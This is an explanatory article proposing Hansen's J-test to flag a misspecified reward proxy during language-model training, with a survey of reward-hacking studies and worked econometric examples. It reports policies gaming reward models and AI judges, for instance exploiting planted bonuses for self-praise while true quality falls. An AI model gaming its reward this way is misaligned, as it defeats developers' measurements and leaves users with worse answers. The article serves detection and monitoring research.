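# Testing several reward proxies against each other with Hansen's J-test to detect a misspecified one

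## Why compare several reward proxies during optimisation?

Developers usually train a language model to score well on a measurable proxy for quality, but training hard against a proxy can raise the score while quality stalls or declines. Several proxies for the same quality ought to agree on how much the model has improved, so one AI safety proposal is to treat a statistically clear disagreement between them as a warning. The proposal would use the Sargan-Hansen J-test from econometrics to detect such disagreement. This test checks whether all the conditions on an unknown quantity can hold at once when there are more of them than needed to estimate it.

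### Training a model against a score

A language model takes a text, the *prompt*, and produces another, the *response*. It can answer the same prompt in many ways, and its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each response. Policy optimisation changes the policy so that better responses become more probable.

"Better" has to become a number first. The *true reward* is the quality that developers want the system to have, and nobody observes it directly. A *reward proxy* is any score that developers use in its place. The best-known kind is a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of such comparisons. To the question of who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa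 and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. Training on many such pairs usually relies on the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which the chance that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward. Adding ten points to every reward leaves the probability unchanged, so preference data cannot determine the zero point of the scale. Raw scores from two reward models are therefore not comparable, and any comparison of proxies has to deal with this first.

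Developers also use AI judges, which are language models instructed to grade responses, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria for the prompt). For programming and mathematics, they can use automatic checks, such as running a program's tests or comparing a final answer with the known one. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), reward models reduce varied human values to a single number, AI judges introduce another model's blind spots, and automatic checks pass a right answer regardless of how the system reached it.

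The simplest way to optimise for a proxy is *best-of-n selection*, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger selection, but the model doesn't change. Reinforcement learning does change the model. The policy generates responses, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

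### The proxy rises and the true reward falls

*Over-optimisation* means pushing a proxy's score past the point where the true reward stops rising or starts to fall. Researchers often call it reward hacking, a broader term that also covers tampering with the score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of how the true reward changes as a policy is optimised against a proxy. Tracking the true reward across many experiments would have required too many human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in its place. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised policies against the proxies, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with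 both the proxies and the gold model. The gold score first rose with the proxy score, then peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two short formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The first formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, so optimising twice as far as the peak loses the whole improvement. The researchers chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, though the researchers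 suspected that this result depended on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what kind of error can make the gold score fall, and this bears directly on the choice of test. Suppose that a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then wastes some effort on lucky noise, but the expected true reward still goes up with the proxy, by the fraction

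$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of each further point. Ordinary noise of this sort flattens the curve and never bends it down. The researchers put most of the decline down to systematic error on unfamiliar responses. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, for instance, it will go on rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps.

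Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) later measured that kind of failure in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They sorted the responses from a training run by whether they contained word choices without support in the reward model's training data. The reward model picked the better of two responses 75.91% of the time when the data supported the wording and 58.10% of the time when it did not, where chance is 50%. Unsupported responses became more frequent as training went on. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) build the same pattern into their definition of reward hacking, in which the proxy and true reward correlate under a reference policy but the correlation breaks down under optimisation.

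### The problem in 2026

Collecting more comparisons helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n up to 8,192. The highest gold score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the safe KL budget also grows slowly, with the logarithm itself. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, as they did, multiplies the data by 500 but only roughly doubles the logarithm.

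AI judges produce the same curve as reward models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical prompts with a cheap judge as the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company graded the same responses. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

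There is also no single safe number of steps after which to stop training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a judge by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of their eight set-ups the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. The researchers could date the onset because they knew the flaw in advance, which developers of real systems do not.

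Many remedies change the reward itself. Developers can average several reward models or drop random criteria from the rubric at each step, as Yang and colleagues do, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. An alarm complements these remedies because it has to detect whatever flaw they leave. The usual alarm checks the training reward against other judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three judges from different model families, among the strongest then available, and kept them out of the training reward. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of rubric criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that all three outside judges rejected. With a weak training judge on medical prompts, that share rose from 39% to 65%. The HealthBench score, which the researchers measured separately,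 peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

All these comparisons require ranking one judge or panel above the training judge beforehand and attributing any gap between them to the training judge's errors. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge shifts its whole curve up or down but cannot make the two curves diverge, so divergence is evidence of hacking. They also caution that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes, and the curves alone cannot exclude that. The ranking is also harder to defend when the training judge is already among the best models available.

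### What a conflict shows

Comparing reward proxies can show that at least one is wrong, even if we can't rank them. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns rewards from what people say confidently infers that she prefers toast, while one that learns from what people do infers just as confidently that she prefers cake. An observer who doesn't know what Alice wants can still conclude that at least one method is confidently wrong. They recommend spreading belief over a wider range of possible rewards instead, including ones that lie between the two.

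During training, the same argument applies to gains. A proxy's *calibrated gain* is the average rise in its score from the starting policy to the current one, put on a scale common to all proxies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one proxy has a calibrated gain of 0.8 and another has 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.05 and with independent errors. The difference is about seven times its own standard error, which is too large to be plausibly explained by noise. At least one of them is therefore a *misspecified proxy*, meaning that its calibrated gain differs systematically from the gain in true reward. If the standard errors were 0.4 instead, noise could easily explain the difference.

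The argument assumes that both proxies are meant to measure the same quantity. A brevity score and an accuracy score can diverge even when neither is misspecified. Even when two proxies for the same quantity conflict, the conflict doesn't reveal the true gain, which could be 0.8, 0.3, something in between, or below zero.

Proxies should be compared during training because their faults may not show beforehand. Every calibrated gain is zero at the start by definition, and reward models that agree well on ordinary responses can still differ on the unusual ones that optimisation produces. Training probably also affects the proxies unevenly, because it amplifies the errors of the proxy in the objective, but amplifies another proxy's errors only to the extent that the two share them.

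*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for the field, suggests one possible defence against reward hacking is to combine different proxies for the same informal objective, by averaging them or taking the lowest, so that the reward is harder to game. A separate section, on systems that meet unfamiliar data, discusses the generalised method of moments, the econometric framework to which the J-test belongs. That section is about drawing conclusions from partial assumptions, such as estimating a model's error rate on unlabelled data by assuming that certain errors are independent. The paper does not connect the two ideas or propose using the J-test to compare reward proxies.

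### The proposal and its main difficulty

At intervals during training, developers score responses from the starting policy and the current policy with several reward proxies and compute each proxy's calibrated gain. If every proxy is sound, these gains all estimate the same unknown number, the true gain, and differ only through sampling error. One proxy is enough to estimate the true gain, so the others provide extra conditions for testing whether the proxies agree. The J-statistic measures how far the calibrated gains are from the single number that fits them best. When it is larger than chance would readily produce, the developers conclude that at least one proxy is misspecified and pause to investigate.

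No published study appears to have applied the J-test to reward proxies during a training run, so the case for doing so rests on econometric theory and on experiments with other aims. The closest published method may be a significance test in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), but it uses a single reward model and doesn't compare proxies. It flags responses that lie unusually far from the starting policy's responses in that model's internal representation.

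The obvious worry is that the proxies might all be wrong together. Write the calibrated gain of proxy $j$ as

$$g_j = \Delta + c + b_j + \text{noise}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gain, $c$ is a *shared bias*, the same in every proxy, and $b_j$ is the proxy's own bias. Subtract one proxy's gain from another's and $c$ disappears along with $\Delta$. If every $b_j$ is zero, the proxies agree perfectly on $\Delta + c$, and they go on agreeing if $\Delta$ turns negative while $c$ grows to cover the loss. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already warned that some bad behaviours may affect all the rewards in a correlated manner, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for their own method when both inputs endorse the same undesirable behaviour. Econometricians know the difficulty in general form: *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable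 Models* (2025) credits Whitney Newey with pointing out, in 1985, that the J-test has no power against certain kinds of misspecification.

Shared bias is also a practical concern. In one experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a strong judge and a rubric, then asked other strong judges to compare it with the starting model. Judges who used the rubric favoured the trained model, while judges without it favoured the starting model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. A panel of only rubric-based judges could have agreed unanimously and still missed the decline in accuracy and concision.

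## How does the Sargan-Hansen J-test work?

If a crate is weighed on only one scale, there is nothing to check the reading against. With a second scale, both readings should equal the crate's weight apart from random error, so a single weight has to fit both readings and may fit them poorly.

### One unknown and two estimates

In an invented example, the first scale gives an average of 70.3 kilograms over many weighings and the second gives 70.0. Each average has a standard error of 0.1, and the two errors are independent. For any candidate weight θ, take the distance from θ to each average in standard errors, square both distances and add them:

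$$Q(\theta)=\left(\frac{70.3-\theta}{0.1}\right)^2+\left(\frac{70.0-\theta}{0.1}\right)^2$$

The sum is smallest at θ = 70.15, 1.5 standard errors from each average, where it equals 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5. This minimum is the J-statistic. With only the first scale, the minimum would be zero, at θ = 70.3, even if that scale were badly wrong.

To judge whether 4.5 is large, we need to know how the minimum behaves when both scales are sound. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the errors of the two averages, in standard errors, and suppose that both are normally distributed. At the true weight the sum of squares is

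$$u_1^2+u_2^2=\frac{(u_1+u_2)^2}{2}+\frac{(u_1-u_2)^2}{2}$$

Changing θ shifts both distances by the same amount, so it can bring their sum to zero but cannot change their difference. Minimising over θ therefore removes the first term on the right and leaves the second, which is J. Since $u_1-u_2$ has variance 2, J is the square of one standard normal variable.

Such a square has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and the sum of k independent squares of this kind has a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. A chi-square variable with one degree of freedom has a 5% chance of exceeding 3.84 and about a 3.4% chance of exceeding 4.5. A test at the conventional 5% level therefore rejects the hypothesis that one weight fits both scales.

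### Moment conditions and the J-statistic

The general test replaces "this scale is right on average" with a *moment condition*, a statement that some average equals zero at the right value of an unknown parameter. For the first scale, with reading $X_1$, the condition is $E[X_1-\theta]=0$, where E denotes the average over the whole population of possible readings. A model with several conditions has the form

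$$E[m(X,\theta)]=0$$

Here X is one observation, θ contains p unknown parameters, and m is a list of l functions, one for each condition. For the scales, l = 2 and p = 1. It takes p conditions to determine θ, and econometricians call the remaining l − p the *overidentifying restrictions*.

Real data provide only a sample average of the conditions over N observations:

$$\bar g(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}m(X_i,\theta)$$

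When l is larger than p, usually no θ makes all l averages exactly zero, even if the model is correct. The *generalised method of moments* (GMM) chooses the θ that brings them as close to zero as possible by minimising $\bar g(\theta)'W\bar g(\theta)$, where the prime turns a column into a row and W is an l-by-l matrix of weights. Hansen (1982), in *Large Sample Properties of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators*, developed the method in this general form, which allows θ to enter the conditions nonlinearly and observations to be correlated over time.

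The best weight matrix is $S^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix of $\sqrt N\,\bar g$ at the true parameter. For independent observations, $S$ is $E[mm']$. Weighting by $S^{-1}$ generalizes dividing by the standard error in the scales example. It gives noisy conditions less weight and avoids counting two conditions with strongly correlated errors as two separate pieces of evidence. Newey (2007) shows in the lecture notes *Generalized Method of Moments* that this choice also gives the estimate of θ with the smallest variance in large samples.

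Since S depends on the unknown θ, the usual procedure has two steps. The analyst first estimates θ with some simple weight matrix and uses that estimate to compute $\hat S$. Minimising again with the weights $\hat S^{-1}$ gives the final estimate $\hat\theta$ and the statistic

$$J=N\,\bar g(\hat\theta)'\,\hat S^{-1}\,\bar g(\hat\theta)$$

With other weights, the formula still measures a distance, but that distance no longer follows the chi-square distribution. The documentation of PyBLP, a software package for estimating product demand, warns users about this.

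### Why there are l − p degrees of freedom

The reasoning for the two scales carries over to any number of conditions. By the central limit theorem, $\sqrt N\,\bar g$ at the true parameter is approximately normal in a large sample, with mean zero and covariance S. Multiplying it by $S^{-1/2}$ gives a vector U of l independent standard normal variables. If the analyst knew the true θ instead of estimating it, the statistic would be the squared length of U, which has a chi-squared distribution with l degrees of freedom.

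Estimation makes the statistic smaller. Close to the true parameter, the averages change almost linearly with θ, at rates given by an l-by-p matrix of derivatives G. A change in θ can therefore shift U only along the p columns of $H=S^{-1/2}G$. Finding the shift that leaves the shortest vector is an ordinary least-squares problem, and the vector that remains is

$$\left[I-H(H'H)^{-1}H'\right]U$$

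where I is the identity matrix. This expression is U without the part that lies in the p-dimensional space of those columns.

J is the squared length of this vector. Rotating the axes does not change the joint distribution of independent standard normal variables, so we can rotate them until p axes lie in the space that θ can reach. Estimation sets those p coordinates to zero. The other l − p coordinates are still independent standard normals, so J, the sum of their squares, follows a chi-square distribution with l − p degrees of freedom. The mean of J is l − p, and the 5% threshold is 3.84 for one degree of freedom, 5.99 for two and 18.3 for ten.

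If l = p, no coordinates remain. There are as many equations as unknowns, so $\hat\theta$ generally solves them all exactly and J is zero whether or not the conditions are true. As Newey puts it, estimating the parameters uses up p of the conditions, and only the rest can provide a test.

### An example with instruments

The test is older than GMM. Sargan (1958) developed it in *The Estimation of Economic Relationships using Instrumental Variables* for a problem that is common in economics. Suppose a school wants to know how many exam points an hour of tutoring adds. Comparing students who had more tutoring with those who had less could mislead, because struggling students may seek more of it. An *instrument* is a variable that changes how much tutoring students get but has no other connection with their scores. A lottery for free tutoring vouchers could serve as one. Dividing the winners'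 extra points by their extra hours then gives the effect of an hour.

One instrument is enough to estimate one effect. Sargan studied the choice that arises when there are more. Suppose half of the school's 1,000 students win the lottery, and the school also sends a letter about tutoring to a random half of the students, chosen independently of the lottery. The results, again invented, are as follows.

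| Instrument | Extra hours of tutoring | Extra exam points | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Letter | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To compute J, code each instrument as +1 for students who received it and −1 for the others, and measure hours and scores from their averages. The moment condition for each instrument is that it has zero covariance with the part of the score that tutoring does not explain. With this coding, a covariance is half the difference between the two groups, so the sample averages of the conditions at a slope of β points per hour are

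$$\bar g_{\text{voucher}}(\beta)=3-\beta,\qquad \bar g_{\text{letter}}(\beta)=0.5-0.5\beta$$

Suppose that the unexplained part of the score has a standard deviation of 10 points for all students. The two instruments are independent, so S is a diagonal matrix with 100 in both places, and the function to minimise is

$$1000\times\frac{(3-\beta)^2+(0.5-0.5\beta)^2}{100}$$

The minimum is at β = 2.6, closer to the voucher's slope of 3 than to the letter's slope of 1, because the voucher changes tutoring more and so gives the more precise estimate. At this slope, the two averages are 0.4 and −0.8, their squares sum to 0.80, and J is 8.0. With two conditions and one parameter, there is one degree of freedom, and a value this large would occur by chance about once in 200 samples. The school should conclude that no single slope satisfies both conditions.

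When the errors have equal variance, as they do here, J can be calculated more simply. Davidson and MacKinnon (2015), in *Bootstrap Tests for Overidentification in Linear Regression Models*, recommend regressing the leftover part of the outcome on the instruments. If the instruments are valid, they should explain almost none of it. Here they explain 0.8% of its variance, and 0.008 times 1,000 students again gives a J of 8.0. Because J is multiplied by the sample size, it would be only 2.0 with 250 students and the same two slopes, and the test would not reject.

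### What the null hypothesis asserts

The null hypothesis of the J-test is that there is some value θ\* at which all l moment conditions hold:

$$H_0:\ \text{there is a } \theta^* \text{ such that } E[m(X,\theta^*)]=0$$

The null hypothesis doesn't require θ\* to be the true parameter. Suppose instead that in the school example the true effect of tutoring is 1 point per hour, and that both the voucher and the letter came with free practice exams, which raised scores by 4 points for voucher winners and 2 points for students who got the letter. Voucher winners then gain 2 points from two hours of tutoring and 4 from the practice exams, or 3 points per hour of tutoring. Students who got the letter gain 1 point from one hour and 2 from the practice exams, which is also 3 points per hour. Both instruments are invalid and the estimate is three times the true effect, yet the null hypothesis is true.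 The test will reject in only about 5% of samples, however large the samples are.

Parente and Santos Silva (2012) argue in *A cautionary note on tests of overidentifying restrictions* that these tests give little information on whether a model's moment conditions are valid, and none on whether the parameters of interest can be identified. Their reason is that an economic model implies moment conditions at the true parameter value, while the test only checks whether the conditions all hold at some single parameter value.

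Kiviet (2015), in *Discriminating between (in)valid external instruments and (in)valid exclusion restrictions*, accepts the logic but blames how analysts interpret the test. A statistic with l − p degrees of freedom can test only l − p of the l conditions, and only if the analyst assumes the other p are valid. That assumption is untestable, so the analyst should state it openly and defend it on other grounds.

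The explanation of the original tutoring results depends on that assumption. If the school assumes that the voucher is valid, an hour is worth 3 points. Students who got the letter had one extra hour but gained only 1 point, so the letter itself must have lowered their scores by 2 points, perhaps by discouraging them. If the school assumes instead that the letter is valid, an hour is worth 1 point, and the voucher must have added 4 points in some other way. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and J is 8.0 under either. As Mikusheva (2007) writes in lecture notes on the test, a rejection "merely means the moment conditions contradict one another".

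I think Kiviet makes the stronger case about how to use the test, though the two sides hardly differ on the mathematics.

 

### Small samples, centring and too many conditions

The chi-square distribution is a large-sample approximation, and some instruments can make it inaccurate. If the letter hardly changed how much tutoring students got, its condition would hardly depend on β, and the linear approximation behind the l − p degrees of freedom would fail. Such *weak instruments* are common. Studies of how consumers shift spending over time often use past economic indicators as instruments. *Overidentification testing with weak instruments* (2025) lists several of these studies in which the J-test rejects, but the rejections are doubtful because the instruments are weak and the error variance is uneven. The two scales do not have this problem, because each reading moves one for one with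 the weight.

The bootstrap is a common remedy for small samples. The analyst simulates many samples from an estimated model in which the null hypothesis holds, computes the statistic in each, and counts how often it exceeds the observed one. Davidson and MacKinnon found that the best bootstrap versions of the test performed very well unless the instruments were very weak. In the most extreme cases, these versions improved little on the standard thresholds.

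Analysts also have to decide whether to *centre* the weight matrix. The standard estimate of S averages the products $mm'$ as they are, while the centred estimate first subtracts the sample mean $\bar g$ from each m. If the null hypothesis is true, $\bar g$ is close to zero and the choice makes no difference in large samples. If it is false, the uncentred estimate counts part of the violation as noise, which lowers J. With both versions evaluated at the same θ, a little algebra gives

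$$J_{\text{uncentred}}=\frac{J_{\text{centred}}}{1+J_{\text{centred}}/N}$$

For the school, centring would change J by less than 0.1. But with 50 observations and a centred J of 50, the uncentred J would be only 25. The formula also implies that the uncentred J is always below N, however badly the conditions conflict.

That ceiling matters when there are many conditions. Bowsher (2000), in *On Testing Overidentifying Restrictions in Dynamic Panel Data Models*, simulated data on 100 individuals over T periods, with each person's current value depending on the previous one. Earlier values serve as instruments, so the number of conditions grows from 6 at T = 5 to 91 at T = 15. A test at the 10% level should reject a true null hypothesis 10% of the time, but the J-test rejected it 8% of the time at T = 11, 2% at T = 13 and never at T = 15. The ceiling can explain the lack of rejections at T =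 15. With 91 conditions and one parameter, there are 90 degrees of freedom and the 10% threshold is 107.6, but an uncentred J from 100 individuals cannot reach 100.

At T = 15 the test also failed to detect false conditions. When Bowsher cut the 91 conditions to 25 by keeping only the most recent instruments, the test detected the same violation about 90% of the time.

Extra conditions can weaken the test even without a ceiling. Each one that holds adds noise to J and raises the threshold without adding evidence of a conflict elsewhere. If a violation raises the average of J by 10, the standard chi-square formulas imply that a 5% test detects it about 89% of the time with one degree of freedom and about 40% with twenty. Simulations in *Increasing the Power of Moment-based Tests* (Woutersen, 2022) show a similar loss. With 50 observations, a test on 2 well-chosen conditions detected a violation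 81% of the time, compared with 56% for a test on 17 conditions. The two-condition test's detection rate rose to 84% when the other 15 variables were used only to remove predictable variation from the covariance estimate, which is a more elaborate form of centring.

Too many conditions can also cause false alarms. When Woutersen's tests used many conditions and allowed for uneven error variance, they rejected a true null hypothesis between 46% and 81% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The risk depends on the number of conditions relative to the sample size, because the analyst has to estimate every entry of S from the data. In *SLIM*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated a model of consumer demand with 576 conditions and 380 parameters, in samples that ran to 100,000 observations and more. Their J-tests rejected a true null hypothesis about as often as intended.

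To check whether a test that does not reject had any chance of rejecting, Bowsher proposes adding a condition known to be false and running the test again. If J is still below the threshold, the original result is no evidence that the conditions agree.

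## How can reward proxies be turned into conditions the test can check?

Both scales in the crate example read in kilograms, so a single weight could fit both readings, but reward proxies have no common unit. One reward model may give a response 3.1 points, another −0.4 and an AI judge 8 out of 10, and all three may measure quality well. Developers therefore have to convert the raw scores into averages that would match, or follow some other known pattern, if every proxy tracked the same quality.

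The conditions can compare the sizes of the proxies' gains, the ratios between those gains at several checkpoints, or how the proxies' scores vary together across responses. The mathematics comes from econometrics and the statistics of psychological testing.

### Offsets and scales

In the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, predicted preferences depend only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. A reward model could add 5 points to every answer about cooking and subtract 2 points from every answer about tax law without changing any predicted preference. Training on preferences therefore leaves a separate offset undetermined for each prompt, and an average score over many prompts includes the average of these arbitrary offsets.

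The model determines a scale for reward, but that scale depends on how consistent the raters are. If raters pick the better of two responses 73% of the time, the fitted difference in reward is 1. If more careful raters pick it 88% of the time, the fitted difference for the same two responses is 2. Two sound reward models trained on different raters' choices can therefore show gains that differ by a factor of two. AI judges use other scales, such as marks out of ten or the share of rubric criteria met.

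*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) sets out when two reward functions should count as equivalent for a system that takes many actions in a row. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best. Neither does *potential shaping*, which assigns a value to every state of the environment and adds the change in that value to the reward at each step. Over a long run these additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state. For a language model that gives one response per prompt, the starting state is the prompt, so shaping adds the same offset to every response to a given prompt.

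Their distance between reward functions, EPIC, removes the shaping and then computes $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations. It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, show why a distance between raw rewards would be useless. Multiplying a reward function and its exact negative by a tiny number brings them as close together as we like, but they still rank all policies in opposite orders. The STARC metrics also remove whatever does not affect the ranking of policies, and then divide each reward by its overall size. A small STARC distance guarantees that optimising one reward sacrifices little of the other, for any pair of policies. EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal policies, so it does not apply to a policy halfway through training.

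Developers can use these distances to decide what to remove before comparing proxies, but they still need to compare gains. Suppose the current policy ends every response with a phrase that earns 0.3 extra points from one proxy. Because every response gets the same bonus, that proxy's correlation with the others over the current policy's responses doesn't change. The bonus appears in full only in the average score difference between the current policy and the starting one.

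The choice of responses also matters. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first step evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. Choosing responses is easier for an alarm, because the ones that matter are those the policy is producing, which developers already have.

### Calibrated gains

To remove the offset, developers give the same prompt to both policies and subtract one score from the other. Dividing by a scale for the proxy then gives the calibrated gain on that prompt:

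$$d_{ik}=\frac{r_k(x_i,y_i^{\text{new}})-r_k(x_i,y_i^{\text{old}})}{s_k}$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^{\text{new}}$ and $y_i^{\text{old}}$ are responses from the current and starting policies, $r_k$ is the raw score from proxy k, and $s_k$ is its scale. Both scores contain the same offset, so it cancels. The average of $d_{ik}$ over N prompts is the proxy's calibrated gain, $\bar d_k$. Developers can draw several responses per prompt to reduce noise, but they should first average the scores within each prompt and use the number of prompts as N, because responses to the same prompt are not independent.

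In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) similarly separate judges' scores into quality, an offset for each prompt, and an error that depends on the response. They note that putting judges on a common overall scale does not remove a judge's offsets for particular prompts. Developers therefore need both the subtraction and the common scale.

Dividing each proxy's gain by the standard deviation of its scores at the starting policy fails when some proxies are noisier than others. In an invented example, two proxies measure quality in the same unit, and quality has a variance of 1 across the starting policy's responses. One proxy adds noise with a variance of 0.44, so its scores have a standard deviation of 1.2. The other adds noise with a variance of 3, so its scores have a standard deviation of 2. If the policy's average quality rises by 0.6, the standardised gains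 are 0.5 and 0.3. With enough prompts, the J-test will reject even though both proxies measure the improvement correctly.

Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, warn against standardising for this reason. They study experiments in which several imperfect measures record one outcome that nobody observes directly, such as an attitude in a survey. Their solution is to adopt one measure's unit, as one might choose kilometres over miles, and estimate the other scales relative to it. An ordinary regression of one measure on another would give too small a slope, because the measure on the right-hand side contains noise. A third measure can serve as an instrument:

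$$\frac{s_2}{s_1}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r_2,r_3)}{\operatorname{Cov}(r_1,r_3)}$$

Independent noise affects variances but not covariances, so this ratio correctly equals 1 in the invented example. For reward proxies, developers would compute it from the score differences within pairs of starting-policy responses to the same prompt. The ratio is accurate only if the third proxy's errors are uncorrelated with those of the other two.

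If that is doubtful, developers can calibrate every proxy against a common target, such as human ratings of some of the starting policy's responses. Afrin and Shihab recommend this when equal steps in a raw score do not represent equal steps in quality, and suggest fitting a curve that never decreases. They say that converting scores to ranks is not enough to make them comparable across judges. They also keep the calibration data separate from the data for training and final evaluation.

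Developers should calibrate the scales at the starting policy, because scales refitted to the current policy's gains could absorb the inflation that developers want to detect. This assumes that each scale still holds for the responses that training produces, which may look quite different from the starting policy's.

Errors in the scales matter more as the number of prompts grows. A scale that is 5% too small turns a gain of 0.50 into 0.526. With 100 prompts and a standard error of 0.1, that difference is only about a quarter of a standard error. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the same difference is 2.6 standard errors, which can cause a false alarm. Developers can avoid this by adding the conditions that determine the scales to the same GMM system, so that the weight matrix reflects the uncertainty in both sets of conditions. Fu and Green found that the simpler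 two-step method, which treats estimated scales as known, gave standard errors that were too small.

### Comparing the sizes of gains

If all K proxies are sound, their calibrated gains have the same expected value θ, the gain in true reward. This gives one moment condition per proxy:

$$E[d_k-\theta]=0\qquad\text{for } k=1,\dots,K$$

There are K conditions and one unknown, so K − 1 restrictions remain. Two proxies are enough for a test.

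Suppose four proxies score both policies on 100 prompts, and their average calibrated gains are 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.80. Each proxy's gain has a variance of 1 across prompts, so each average has a standard error of 0.1. The gains from any two proxies have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, partly because the policy really improves more on some prompts than on others.

Since the proxies have equal variances and correlations, the best estimate of θ is the simple average, 0.575. The deviations from it are −0.075, −0.055, −0.095 and 0.225, and their squares sum to 0.0683. With variance σ² and correlation ρ, the covariance matrix is

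$$S=\sigma^2\left[(1-\rho)I+\rho\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1'\right]$$

where **1** is a column of ones. The deviations sum to zero, so the second term has no effect on J, which becomes

$$J=\frac{N\sum_k(\bar d_k-\hat\theta)^2}{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}=\frac{100\times0.0683}{0.5}=13.66$$

The 5% threshold for three degrees of freedom is 7.81, so the test rejects. Four sound proxies would produce a value this large about three times in a thousand. With an uncentred weight matrix, J would be 12.02, and the test would still reject.

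The correlation between the proxies greatly affects the result, because noise that affects all four alike moves their gains together and cannot explain a gap between them. An analyst who treated the proxies as independent would divide by 1 instead of 0.5, get a J of 6.83 and miss the conflict. Developers should therefore score the same responses with every proxy and estimate the correlations from the data.

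The same formula gives the smallest fault the test can detect with a given probability. With four proxies and the variances above, the test has an 80% chance of rejecting when one proxy's gain differs from the others by about 0.27. With 1,000 prompts, a difference of about 0.085 gives the same chance.

### Comparing ratios across checkpoints

Developers may not trust their scales, or may have no way to calibrate them. They can still run a test if they have several checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy from different stages of training. Let $d_{kt}$ be the gain of proxy k from the starting policy to checkpoint t, after subtraction within each prompt but in the proxy's own unit. If each proxy responds to quality at a constant rate $\lambda_k$, then

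$$E[d_{kt}]=\lambda_k\theta_t$$

K proxies and T checkpoints provide KT conditions. The unknowns are the T gains in quality and K − 1 scales, because one proxy's scale can serve as the unit. This leaves

$$KT-T-(K-1)=(K-1)(T-1)$$

restrictions. Together they say that the ratio between any two proxies' gains is the same at every checkpoint. With one checkpoint there are none, since a free scale can explain any single gain.

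In a hypothetical run, the sound proxies gain 0.25 by step 200 and 0.50 by step 400. Another proxy gains 0.25 and then 0.80, so its ratio to the others rises from 1.0 to 1.6, and the test will reject given enough prompts. If that proxy had gained 0.40 and then 0.80, the ratio would have been 1.6 both times, and the test would not detect the problem because a difference in scale could explain the whole excess. A test of gains that used scales taken from the starting policy would detect it.

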